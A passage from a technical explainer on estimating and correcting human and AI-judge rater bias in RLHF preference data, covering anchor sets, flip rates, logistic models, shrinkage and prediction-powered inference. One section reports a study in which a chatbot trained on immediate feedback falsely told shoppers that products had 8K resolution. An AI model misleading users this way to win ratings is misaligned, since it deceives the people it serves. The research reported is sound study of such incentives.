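Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used checks of this kind to build comparisons for a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They drew up to 500 prompts from each of five existing test sets, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Four language models wrote 32 answers to every prompt they received, and the test sets' own checks marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then discarded prompts that a model always or never got right and, with some exceptions, those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. For each remaining prompt they drew five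 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The final set has 2,555 prompts, or nearly 12,800 pairs.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they tend to be similar in style, and the model made the errors unprompted. A baseline that judged by verbosity alone chose the correct answer in 46% of pairs on average, and in only 31% of the programming pairs. Raters who strongly prefer longer answers would therefore do worse than chance on the programming pairs, and an analyst could measure how much worse. Frick and colleagues used the pairs to test reward models and AI judges. To use them as anchors for human raters, an analyst would also have to collect the raters' labels.

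The check tests only whether the final answer is correct. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer the correct answer, but a model can reach the right option by luck, with reasoning that makes no sense. The 10% floor removes some of these cases, but a model that guesses at random on a question with four options is right 25% of the time and passes the filter. The method also produces no labels for pairs in which both answers are correct and one is clearer, which may be many of the pairs raters judge in practice.

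The other half of the benchmark is 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues describe these votes as an unbiased estimate of real-world preference. The votes may represent what users choose, but nobody verified the choices, so for an anchor set they are ordinary preference labels.

### Judgments made after the consequences are known

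Advice may be checked by looking at what happens to the person who follows it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's ratings. They recruited 200 participants for a simulated online shop and gave each a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The participants could not see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot about them. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

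Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after part of the outcome was visible.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 0.64 |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were nearly equal and slightly favoured the chatbot that gave worse advice. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. People could not tell that such a claim was false until they had acted on it, so reading the answer more carefully would not have helped.

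Judgments made in hindsight can also be wrong. People who did not buy anything received no new information, so a chatbot that talked a user out of a good purchase would not have lost points in the second rating. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so labels based on them can be wrong. Suppose good advice succeeds 70% of the time and poor advice 50% of the time, independently. Good advice alone succeeds in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs, and poor advice alone in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. An analyst who labels pairs by which advice worked would get no label for half of them and a wrong label for 30% of the rest.

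Real consequences can take months to appear, and it may be unethical to let people suffer them, so Liang and colleagues simulated them for training. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, predicted the outcome and judged the chatbot. The researchers argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead, because the chatbot's claims do not influence the simulated outcome. An anchor set has a stricter requirement, because its labels must be correct. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a product will disappoint, the label will be wrong even if the chatbot has no incentive to mislead.

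### Constructed pairs

An analyst can also create a pair by changing a single feature of an answer. If the change inserts a false date or deletes a necessary step, the analyst knows which version is better. These labels cost little, but the errors may not look like natural ones. Frick and colleagues avoided such pairs because, they argued, artificial changes bias how errors look and where they occur. Raters who catch a crudely inserted mistake might still miss the subtler ones that models make.

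Other changes leave the facts alone and test whether a feature sways the judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five such features by having a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured (for example, with lists), heavier in jargon, more flattering to the user or vaguer. Rewriting can introduce other changes, such as smoother phrasing, so they had the model rewrite the altered answer again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Because the same model had produced both versions, they ideally differed only in the feature under study.

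For each feature they collected human choices on 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair and the majority as the final label. They then computed two rates for each preference model, that is, each reward model or AI judge:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the altered answer

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

A high skew alone does not show that a model is wrong. The models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too, and the reward models' miscalibration for structure was only about 15%. An analyst who assumed that lists add nothing and always labelled the plain version as better or equal would have greatly overestimated the bias. For vagueness and jargon, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

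A skew that matches the human rate can also be misleading. Reward models chose the more flattering answer about as often as people did, but on different pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those they judged. To detect this, an analyst needs a label for each pair, not just an average for the whole set.

The way ties are counted affects these miscalibration numbers. Participants could answer "tie", but the formula sets the human label to 1 if the majority favours the altered answer and 0 otherwise. A tie therefore counts the same as a preference for the unaltered answer, and a model that picks the altered answer in such a pair appears wrong.

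These human labels also haven't been verified, as labels in an anchor set must be. For four of the five features, they came from online participants in a study designed to take three to four minutes. If people tend to favour long answers when they judge quickly, the majority of three quick judgements will often favour them too. Bharadwaj and colleagues could use such labels because they were asking whether models depart from ordinary human preferences. To test whether the humans are biased, an analyst would give the same pairs to experts with time to check the content, then compute the two rates for the raters, using the experts' labels in place of the human majority's. Because the pairs are constructed, the analyst knows how the answers differ, but people still have to decide whether that difference makes one of them better.

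### Errors in verified sets

Even carefully checked sets can contain many mistakes. Software developers screened SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming problems with tests that decide whether a solution works, before its release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because AI models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole collection. The research institute Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The corrected edition of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

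Suppose an analyst built comparisons from a programming problem whose test rejects some correct solutions. Some pairs would contain two working programs, one of them marked wrong. A rater who preferred the program marked wrong would appear to have made a mistake.

In the running example, suppose that 5% of the verified labels are wrong at random. Then 5% of the pairs marked "shorter answer better" belong to the other group, where raters choose the longer answer 90% of the time. This raises the estimated flip rate from 40% to 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 90% = 42.5%. The other flip rate rises from 10% to 12.5% in the same way. Random errors in the verified labels therefore make raters look less accurate than they are, while experts who defer to the raters or share their bias have the opposite effect.

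OpenAI's choice of problems suggests looking for wrong labels among the anchors where many capable raters reject the verified label. The analyst should also recheck a random sample of the anchors on which raters and verifiers agreed, since correcting only the disputed ones would make the raters look too accurate.

### When there is no correct label

Some disagreement is not error, and some labels do not reflect a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings described earlier, and found 683 cases in which a person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

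In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were exactly the same, and the two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by their likely cause:

- In 25 cases the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14 cases a person could reasonably weigh the answer in more than one way. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received an 87 and a 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
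- In 4 cases the person seemed to have misread the answer or misunderstood the task.
- In 1 case the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

The researchers sorted the exchanges by their own reading of each one, and a simpler explanation for some of the first group is that people were not paying attention. Either way, an expert could not give a correct label to a pair of ordinary greetings, so such pairs belong in the "undecidable" category.

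The wording of a prompt also affects how people rate it. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings on pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in different words. A correct judgment plausibly exists in this case, and at least one of the two ratings is a mistake.

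People who were more consistent than average rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings are biased in one direction. This does not establish that the consistent people were right. Somebody who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings.

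Repeating a question can show that a label is unstable, but a stable label may still be wrong. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will pass every consistency test, as will one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot detect this kind of misinterpretation, and recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

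The experts' written reasons help separate mistakes from differences in taste. Suppose two lawyers disagree about which of two summaries of a lease is better. If one points out that the longer summary gets the notice period wrong, and the other checks and changes her mind, her first judgment was an error and the pair of summaries now has a verified label. But if both accept that the summaries are accurate, and one prefers a one-page summary to a four-page one, more discussion may produce a consensus without making the label more correct.

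An analyst can sometimes make a question verifiable by narrowing it, for instance to which summary leaves out fewer of the tenant's obligations. The analyst can also survey the people who will use the summaries. If 60% of them prefer the short version after reading both carefully, and raters choose it 75% of the time, the raters overstate that preference by 15 percentage points, although no individual choice is a mistake. If neither approach works, the pair has no verified label. The analyst should exclude it from the estimate of rater error but report how many such pairs there were, because the estimate does not apply to comparisons of that kind.

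## How is a model of rater bias fitted to the anchor set?

Once some pairs have verified labels, the analyst can model the raters' mistakes with a formula for the probability of each label. A formula with few parameters needs few anchors, but it applies the same bias to different kinds of comparison. A formula with more parameters can represent how the bias varies between kinds of comparison, but with few anchors it will also fit chance variation.

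### Two flip rates

The simplest rater bias model has one error rate for each correct answer:

P(rater picks longer | longer is better) = 1 − e₁

P(rater picks longer | shorter is better) = e₀

The analyst estimates the flip rates e₁ and e₀ by counting anchors, as described earlier. In the running example, e₁ is 10% and e₀ is 40%.

The flip rates must be defined by the feature that may cause the bias. Comparison datasets often list the two answers as A and B in random order. If an analyst estimated one flip rate for pairs in which A is better and another for pairs in which B is better, both would come out at 25%, because the longer answer is A half of the time, and the rates would not show the length bias.

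*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the two-rate model to AI judges and estimates the rates from a set of human labels. For seven judges, the comparisons are between Alpaca-13B and various other models, so these rates refer to which model wrote the answer.

Two flip rates can represent any bias that is the same for every pair. They assign the same 40% chance of a flipped label whether one answer is slightly longer than the other or five times as long.

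### An offset for each feature

A logistic model separates the raters' sensitivity to quality from the pull of length:

logit P(rater picks longer) = a·t + g

The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The verified label enters as t, which is +1 if the longer answer is better and −1 if the shorter one is. The number a measures how strongly raters respond to the correct answer, and g is the offset that length adds whichever answer is correct. In the running example:

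- When the longer answer is better, a + g = logit(0.9) ≈ 2.20.
- When the shorter answer is better, −a + g = logit(0.4) ≈ −0.41.
- Half the sum gives g ≈ 0.90, and half the difference gives a ≈ 1.30.

Length alone therefore adds 0.90 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer, which multiplies the odds by about 2.45. Without this offset, the same raters would be right in 79% of pairs of either kind.

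The offset is larger than the 0.62 that a reward model gives longer answers when length is its only input. Both figures come from the same labels, but the 0.62 averages over pairs of different quality, and averaging probabilities in this way pulls log-odds toward zero. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, found the same effect in a simulation. They added signatures to AI answers and gave simulated annotators a planted preference for women's names that averaged 1.00 in log-odds. The votes implied a preference of 0.95 in pairs that differed only in the name, but 0.71 across all pairs in which just one answer had a woman's name.

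Pairs of equal quality give the offset directly, because t is 0 and the formula reduces to g. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 71% of the time, g is 0.90. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, used this design with AI judges by writing each answer in a terse and an elaborated version. When their analysis treated the versions as unrelated answers, every offset fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The data determined the offset once the analysis assigned both versions the same quality. This result depends on the elaboration adding nothing of value, which the researchers could ensure because they wrote it themselves.

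A yes-or-no verified label also omits how much better the better answer is. Suppose longer answers win by a wide margin when they add facts the shorter ones lack, and lose by a narrow margin when they are only padded. Raters with no length bias could then be right in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, because the second group is harder. The fitted offset g would still be 0.90. The flip rates would describe these pairs correctly, but the offset would be wrong for pairs with other margins. If experts record how much better the winning answer is, the analyst can use that margin in place of t.

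### Several features and several kinds of prompt

With more than one feature, the model becomes

logit P(rater picks A) = a·t + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + k

Here t is +1 if A is better and −1 if B is. Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature. If A is always shown first, k is the preference for the first answer. For length, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) uses a common choice, x = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). This is 0.5 when A has 600 words and B has 200, and 0.2 when A has 300 and B has 200. If the offset in the first pair is 0.90, the model predicts an offset of 0.36 in the second.

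This structure needs fewer anchors because it has fewer numbers to estimate. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so a separate pair of flip rates for each combination would require 64 numbers. The logistic model needs only seven, which are the five offsets, a and k. This reduction depends on the assumption that the offsets add up, so that a long answer with bullet points gets the length offset plus the formatting offset.

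Even seven numbers may be too many for a small anchor set. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a model that links AI judges' labels to human ones. It leaves out such features when there are few human annotations, because the features are then hard to use. The simpler model still improved on the judges' raw output.

The choice of features matters as much as their number. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it preferred the more elaborate answer every time, but it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A model with word count as its only feature would average these opposite reactions into a smaller offset that fits neither case.

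Chatbot leaderboards use similar formulas without verified labels. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* found length to be the most influential style feature in such a model, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) fits one to human votes on a French comparison site. These models have a score for each AI system in place of t, so their feature terms measure association with the vote and may include real differences in quality. An estimate by Ferrara and colleagues from MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 human annotators, has the same limitation. Annotators chose the longer answer 73% of the time (0.99 in log-odds) when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Ferrara and colleagues point out that this figure counts every win of the longer answer as bias.

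Bias can also depend on the type of prompt. Suppose half of the pairs in the running example answer factual questions and half are essays:

| Type of prompt | Picks longer when it is better | Picks longer when it is worse | a | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 85% | 20% | 1.56 | 0.17 |
| Essays | 95% | 60% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| All pairs, one model | 90% | 40% | 1.30 | 0.90 |

A single offset of 0.90 is far too large for the factual questions and far too small for the essays. It also hides that most raters choose the longer essay even when the shorter one is better.

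Differences of this kind occur in real labelling. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues studied annotators who classify objects in photographs after seeing a suggested answer. They compared these annotations with a small set collected without suggestions. Annotators leaned toward the suggestion in the Pascal VOC dataset and for kitchen objects in the COCO dataset. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the bias was weak or absent.

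### A separate model for each rater

Some raters may be strongly biased toward length and others hardly at all. An analyst can give each rater j an offset gⱼ, but each rater has usually labelled only a few anchors. A rater who labels ten anchors in which the longer answer is better, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, has a 35% chance of making no mistakes. The rater's estimated log-odds would then be infinite.

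Shrinkage solves this problem by pulling each rater's estimate toward the group average, and it pulls hardest on the estimates with the least data. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's offset from that rater's own anchors, adding a small constant to the counts to avoid infinite values.
2. Calculate the sampling variance Vⱼ of each estimate, which is how much it would vary by chance. For a typical rater with ten anchors of each kind, it is about 0.38.
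3. Calculate the group average, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Suppose it is 0.90.
4. Estimate how much raters really differ. If the raters' estimates have a variance of 0.63, and chance accounts for 0.38, the remaining 0.25 is the real variance, τ². If the result is negative, set it to zero.
5. Combine each rater's estimate with the average, using the weight wⱼ = τ² / (τ² + Vⱼ):

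shrunken offset = wⱼ × own estimate + (1 − wⱼ) × group average

With these numbers, the weight is 0.25 / 0.63, or about 0.40. If the estimate from a rater's own anchors is an offset of 1.90, the shrunken offset is 0.40 × 1.90 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 1.30. With ten times as many anchors, the weight would rise to 0.87 and the shrunken offset to 1.77.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this method to the PRISM chatbot ratings, which run from 0 to 100. A shared reward model scores each answer, and a straight line converts the score into the rating that a particular person would give:

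rating = αⱼ × score + βⱼ

The slope αⱼ reflects how widely person j spreads the ratings, and the offset βⱼ reflects how generous they are. Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 people, shrank the slopes and offsets toward the average, and predicted held-out ratings. The root-mean-square error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each person, and 23.33 with shrinkage, which is 8.58% lower than with the common line. The shrunken lines predicted better than the common line once people had given five ratings each, whereas unshrunken separate lines needed 20 to match it. With about three ratings each, shrinkage did worse than the common line.

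Most of the gain came from learning how generously each person rates. Shrinking the offsets alone lowered the error by 7.46%, and this kind of improvement appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward scores. Generosity matters little for preference labels, because a generous person adds the same number of points to both answers. Shrinkage left accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person preferred unchanged at 68.34%, because a rising line never changes the order of two scores. On the MultiPref comparisons, a formula that had accurately forecast the gain for ratings predicted a gain of 18%, but the observed gain was 0.5%.

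PEBS also has no verified labels. It calibrates each person's line to their own ratings, so if everyone gives long answers ten extra points, a perfectly fitted line will predict those points too. To measure bias, an analyst would apply the same shrinkage to offsets estimated from anchors.

Unverified labels can be enough to fit part of the model. Ferrara and colleagues split each annotator's offset into a shared average and an individual deviation. They prove that if annotators share the same underlying reward and have enough comparisons in common, their votes determine the deviations but not the average. In the simulation with signed answers, 60 annotators cast about 400 votes each, and the recovered offsets correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for names that suggested a gender and 0.98 for names that suggested a race. One group of 20 leaned against Black-coded names, while the annotators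 as a whole favoured them. A model with a single offset for all annotators predicted this group's votes no better than chance, and using individual offsets raised accuracy to 69%.

An analyst could therefore use the plentiful ordinary labels to estimate how each rater deviates from the raters' average bias, and save the anchors for estimating that average. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the average from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased, but they did not test this.

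Experts also differ in how sharply they separate the options and how readily they break ties. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) allows for this in a dataset of questions about mental healthcare by fitting a slope and offset for each expert annotator. An anchor set that combines several experts' scores may need the same adjustment before the scores become verified labels.

### Recalibrating stated probabilities

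Raters can also state how confident they are. A rater who gives a 55% chance that the longer answer is better provides more information than one who only picks it. To correct such statements, an analyst can use a linear function of log-odds:

logit(corrected probability) = α × logit(stated probability) + β

The slope α corrects overconfidence or underconfidence, and β corrects a bias toward one answer. With α = 1 and β = 1, a stated 30% becomes 54%. With α = 2 and β = 0, a stated 70% becomes 84%. The analyst chooses the α and β that maximize the probability of the verified labels.

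This formula predicts the correct answer from the rater's statement, whereas the earlier ones predict the label from the correct answer. Its β therefore also depends on how common each answer is among the anchors. If half of the anchors are positive but only a fifth of the other items are, the corrected log-odds will be too high by log 4, or 1.39, even if raters behave identically on both.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this correction on single images. It studied the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells, and competed for small prizes on DiagnosUs, a medical labelling platform. A third of the images were gold items with known answers. Participants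 learned the correct answer after each gold item, and only gold items counted toward the prizes. Among the remaining images, 20% showed blasts.

The experiment varied the share of blasts among the gold items (20% or 50%) and whether participants answered yes or no or gave a probability. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations. The researchers then corrected the probabilities in two stages. They first fitted α and β for each worker on that worker's gold items, then averaged nine corrected judgments per image and fitted a second α and β to the averages for the gold items. The table gives the share of blasts missed when 20% of the gold items were blasts. Images were classified as blasts if their probability was above 50%.

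| Labels | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| Individual workers, uncorrected | 35–40% |
| Individual workers, each corrected | 58% |
| Nine yes-or-no answers combined | 28% |
| Nine corrected probabilities averaged | about 55% |
| The same averages, corrected again for the crowd | about 9% |

Correcting each worker separately cut false alarms from between 10 and 15% to about 3%, but it made misses more common. Epping and colleagues attribute the extra misses partly to the small number of gold items per worker. Averaging probably causes misses too. When only 20% of images show blasts, a worker who gives a well-calibrated 40% has found evidence in favour of a blast. Two workers who reach 40% independently would together justify about 64%, but their average is still 40%, so the image counts as negative. The averages were in fact too low. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the images with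 averages between 29% and 43% showed blasts.

The crowd-level correction moved many of these images above 50%, while false alarms stayed near 3%. It also made misses fall as the crowd grew, whereas without it they stayed near 55% however many judgments the researchers averaged. The researchers didn't apply the crowd-level correction to uncorrected probabilities, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the worker-level stage contributed anything.

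The researchers then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on images left out of training. The classifiers largely reproduced the pattern in their labels, and those trained on crowd-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts when 20% of the gold items were blasts. Those trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. The classifiers' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels in every condition, so the trained models still needed calibration after the labels were corrected.

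The gold items also changed how people judged. When half of the gold items showed blasts, workers missed fewer blasts in the other images but raised more false alarms. Giving raters feedback on the anchors may therefore alter the bias the anchors are meant to measure. Epping and colleagues recommend choosing feedback items to counteract known biases and keeping a separate monitoring set with the same share of positives as the ordinary items.

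### Checking a fitted model

A model fits the anchors used to estimate it better than it fits new ones. The analyst should therefore set some anchors aside for testing, or divide the set into, for example, five parts and predict each part from a model fitted to the other four. All pairs that share a prompt should go in the same part. Epping and colleagues similarly kept all rotated copies of an image on the same side of the split.

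The held-out anchors allow three comparisons:

- **Predicted and observed choices.** In the example with two kinds of prompt, the single-offset model predicts that raters will choose the longer answer in 40% of pairs where it is worse. In 50 held-out factual pairs and 50 held-out essays of this kind, it expects 20 such mistakes in each group. The analyst would find about 10 and 30, and gaps of that size would rarely arise by chance. The overall total of 40 would match perfectly, so the check has to look at groups.
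- **Models with and without a feature.** *Skewed Score* (2025) tests automated graders for length bias by comparing a model that includes the difference in length with one that leaves it out. A suitable measure is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made. In the same 100 pairs, allowing for the type of prompt lowers this penalty from 0.67 to 0.59.
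- **Corrected and uncorrected labels.** A correction is useful only if it brings labels closer to the verified ones.

A model can predict raters' choices well and still not isolate their shared bias. In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, the individual offsets predicted held-out votes as well as the planted offsets did, but votes alone cannot separate that bias from quality.

An improvement in agreement with verified labels can also mislead. Xu and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's choices on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human-verified labels, using a logistic model that combined the judge's score with differences in length and formatting. In the Neighbor subset, where the worse answers are deliberately appealing, agreement on held-out pairs rose from 58% to 86%. But the longer answer was correct in only 13% of that subset, so never picking the longer answer would have scored about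 87% without using the judge at all. The model may have fitted patterns in how the pairs were built as well as the judge's errors. An analyst can check for this by fitting a model to the features alone and seeing whether adding the raters' labels improves its predictions.

The same researchers propose applying a correction only if the corrected judge agrees with a few trusted anchor comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected judge does. They tested this check on 6,000 random draws for each number of anchors. With five anchors, the check twice enabled a correction that would have removed real quality, and with ten or more it never did. Because the data came from only 60 sets of answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6% of sets. The check was also conservative, and with 40 anchors it enabled the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading the judge.

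### What an omitted feature does

If the model leaves out a feature that affects raters, the estimated offsets of correlated features will include its effect. Suppose that length adds 0.5 to the log-odds and bullet points add 0.4, and that every longer answer in the anchor set also has bullet points. A model with length alone will estimate an offset of 0.9 and fit these anchors perfectly. It will then remove 0.4 too much from a longer answer in plain prose, and it will remove nothing when two answers are of equal length and only one has bullet points, though it should remove 0.4. Held-out anchors drawn in the same way will not expose the error, because the two features always occur together in them too. The analyst needs some pairs that differ in only one of the features.

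Omitting one feature from the bias model can also weaken the correction for a feature it includes. Ferrara and colleagues planted preferences for women's names and Black-coded names in simulated votes, then trained a language model on them. Without correction, the language model signed almost every answer with a favoured type of name. A correction with an offset for each feature removed 89% of the shift toward women's names and 81% of the shift toward Black-coded names. In a single run with only the gender offset, the correction removed 28% of the shift toward women's names and 1% of the shift toward Black-coded names. The language model signed mainly with Black women's names, so the uncorrected preference for Black-coded names also increased its use of women's names.

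No test can rule out every omitted feature, but the analyst can look for them in the held-out anchors where raters chose the wrong answer and the model had given that choice a low probability. Those wrong answers may have something in common, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user. A feature found this way needs to be tested on fresh anchors, because a search through enough mistakes will always turn up some pattern by chance.

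## How is the bias removed from a measured preference rate?

An analyst often wants to correct a single number, such as how often longer answers are better than shorter ones or one AI system's answers are better than another's. Raters have labelled a large pool of comparisons, and the analyst uses an anchor set to estimate their errors. The analyst can then correct the raters' average either by working backwards from their flip rates or by subtracting their average error.

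### Working backwards from the flip rates

Let θ be the true share of pairs in which the longer answer is better, and p the share in which raters choose the longer answer. Let q₁ be the probability that raters choose the longer answer when it is better, and q₀ the probability that they choose the shorter answer when it is better. Both q₁ and q₀ equal 1 minus a flip rate, so in the running example q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.6.

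Raters choose the longer answer either correctly, when it is better, or by mistake, when it is worse. Adding the two cases gives

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the running example, it gives (0.65 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.50, which is correct.

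The same result follows without algebra. These raters would choose the longer answer 40% of the time if it were never better, and 90% of the time if it were always better. The observed 65% is halfway between, so the longer answer must be better in half of the pairs.

Both the size and the direction of the bias depend on θ. If the longer answer were better in 90% of pairs, these raters would choose it in only 85%, because they would wrongly reject it in 9% of all pairs and wrongly choose it in 4%. They overstate the share only when the true share is below 80%.

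### Why the estimate can be unstable

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is the difference between the two extremes, here 90% − 40% = 50 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles any error in p. If raters instead chose the longer answer 70% of the time when it is better and 60% when it is worse, they would still choose it in 65% of pairs overall, but the denominator would be 0.1, so an error of 1 point in p would become 10 points in θ. Errors in the flip rates also matter. If the 60% rate is measured as 58% on the anchors, the estimate of θ rises from 50% to 58%.

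When q₀ + q₁ equals 1, raters choose the longer answer equally often whichever answer is better. As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the observed rate is then the same for every θ, so it contains no information about θ, and the formula divides by zero.

The denominator can be close to zero for real judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an AI model, Mistral Large, mark another model's answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The estimated denominator was 0.094, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247. The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that the judge did better than chance. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator and its interval before relying on a corrected estimate.

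Too few anchors of one kind can also make the estimate imprecise. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a health survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Using error rates from a separate validation study, they correct this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The formula's denominator is 0.91, so the test is far better than chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

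The formula can also return impossible values. With the flip rates of the running example, an observed rate of 35% gives θ = −10%. A small impossible value may be due to chance, and analysts commonly replace it with 0% or 100%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs drawn from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model wrongly marked 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs as similar, so the researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the model marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. A value far below 0% or above 100% suggests that the flip rates do not apply to the pool, and the analyst should investigate before replacing it.

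### Subtracting the average error

Residual correction does not need flip rates. Write each label as 1 if it favours the longer answer and 0 if it favours the shorter one. Then

estimate = average rater label in the pool + average of (verified label − rater label) on the anchors

Suppose 200 anchors match the running example exactly. Raters wrongly choose the longer answer in 40 of them, each giving a difference of −1, and wrongly choose the shorter answer in 10, each giving +1. The average difference is (10 − 40) / 200 = −0.15, and the estimate is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50.

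The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sampling would equal the true share. The proof has three steps:

1. The raters' average in the pool has an expected value of p.
2. If the analyst draws the anchors at random from the same comparisons, the verified labels on them have an expected average of θ and the rater labels an expected average of p. The expected correction is therefore θ − p.
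3. The sum is p + (θ − p) = θ.

None of the steps depends on how the raters err. Even if they are biased only on essays, only late in the day, or only when an answer flatters them, p still cancels. But the raters must label the anchors the same way as the other comparisons, without having seen the verified answers.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few reliable measurements. They extended it from averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. Survey statisticians already used the formula for averages under the name "difference estimator".

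When the analyst draws anchors at random, the Rogan-Gladen estimator also works when flip rates vary from pair to pair, because the average flip rates satisfy the same equation. But it divides one estimate by another, so it is only approximately unbiased, and the approximation is poor with few anchors.

### Weighting the raters' labels

Residual correction can be less precise than using the verified labels alone. If the pool is large, nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the differences between verified and rater labels, and when raters are often wrong, those differences vary more than the verified labels do. For example, suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and raters wrongly favor the longer answer as often as the shorter one. Residual correction is then less precise than the verified labels alone once raters are wrong in more than 25% of pairs.

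Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adding a weight λ:

estimate = average verified label on the anchors + λ × (average rater label in the pool − average rater label on the anchors)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary residual correction in a different order. With λ = 0, it ignores the raters. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because the two rater averages have the same expected value. The weight that minimises the variance is

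λ = Cov(verified, rater) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(rater)]

where n is the number of anchors and N the number of other comparisons. Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly the two labels vary together, and Var is the variance.

For labels with two values, Cov / Var is the difference between how often the longer answer is better when raters choose it and how often it is better when they do not. In the running example, these rates are 69% and 14%, so the ratio is 0.69 − 0.14 = 0.55. If raters choose the longer answer 1 percentage point more often among the anchors than in the pool, the analyst should expect the anchor estimate of θ to be about 0.55 points too high.

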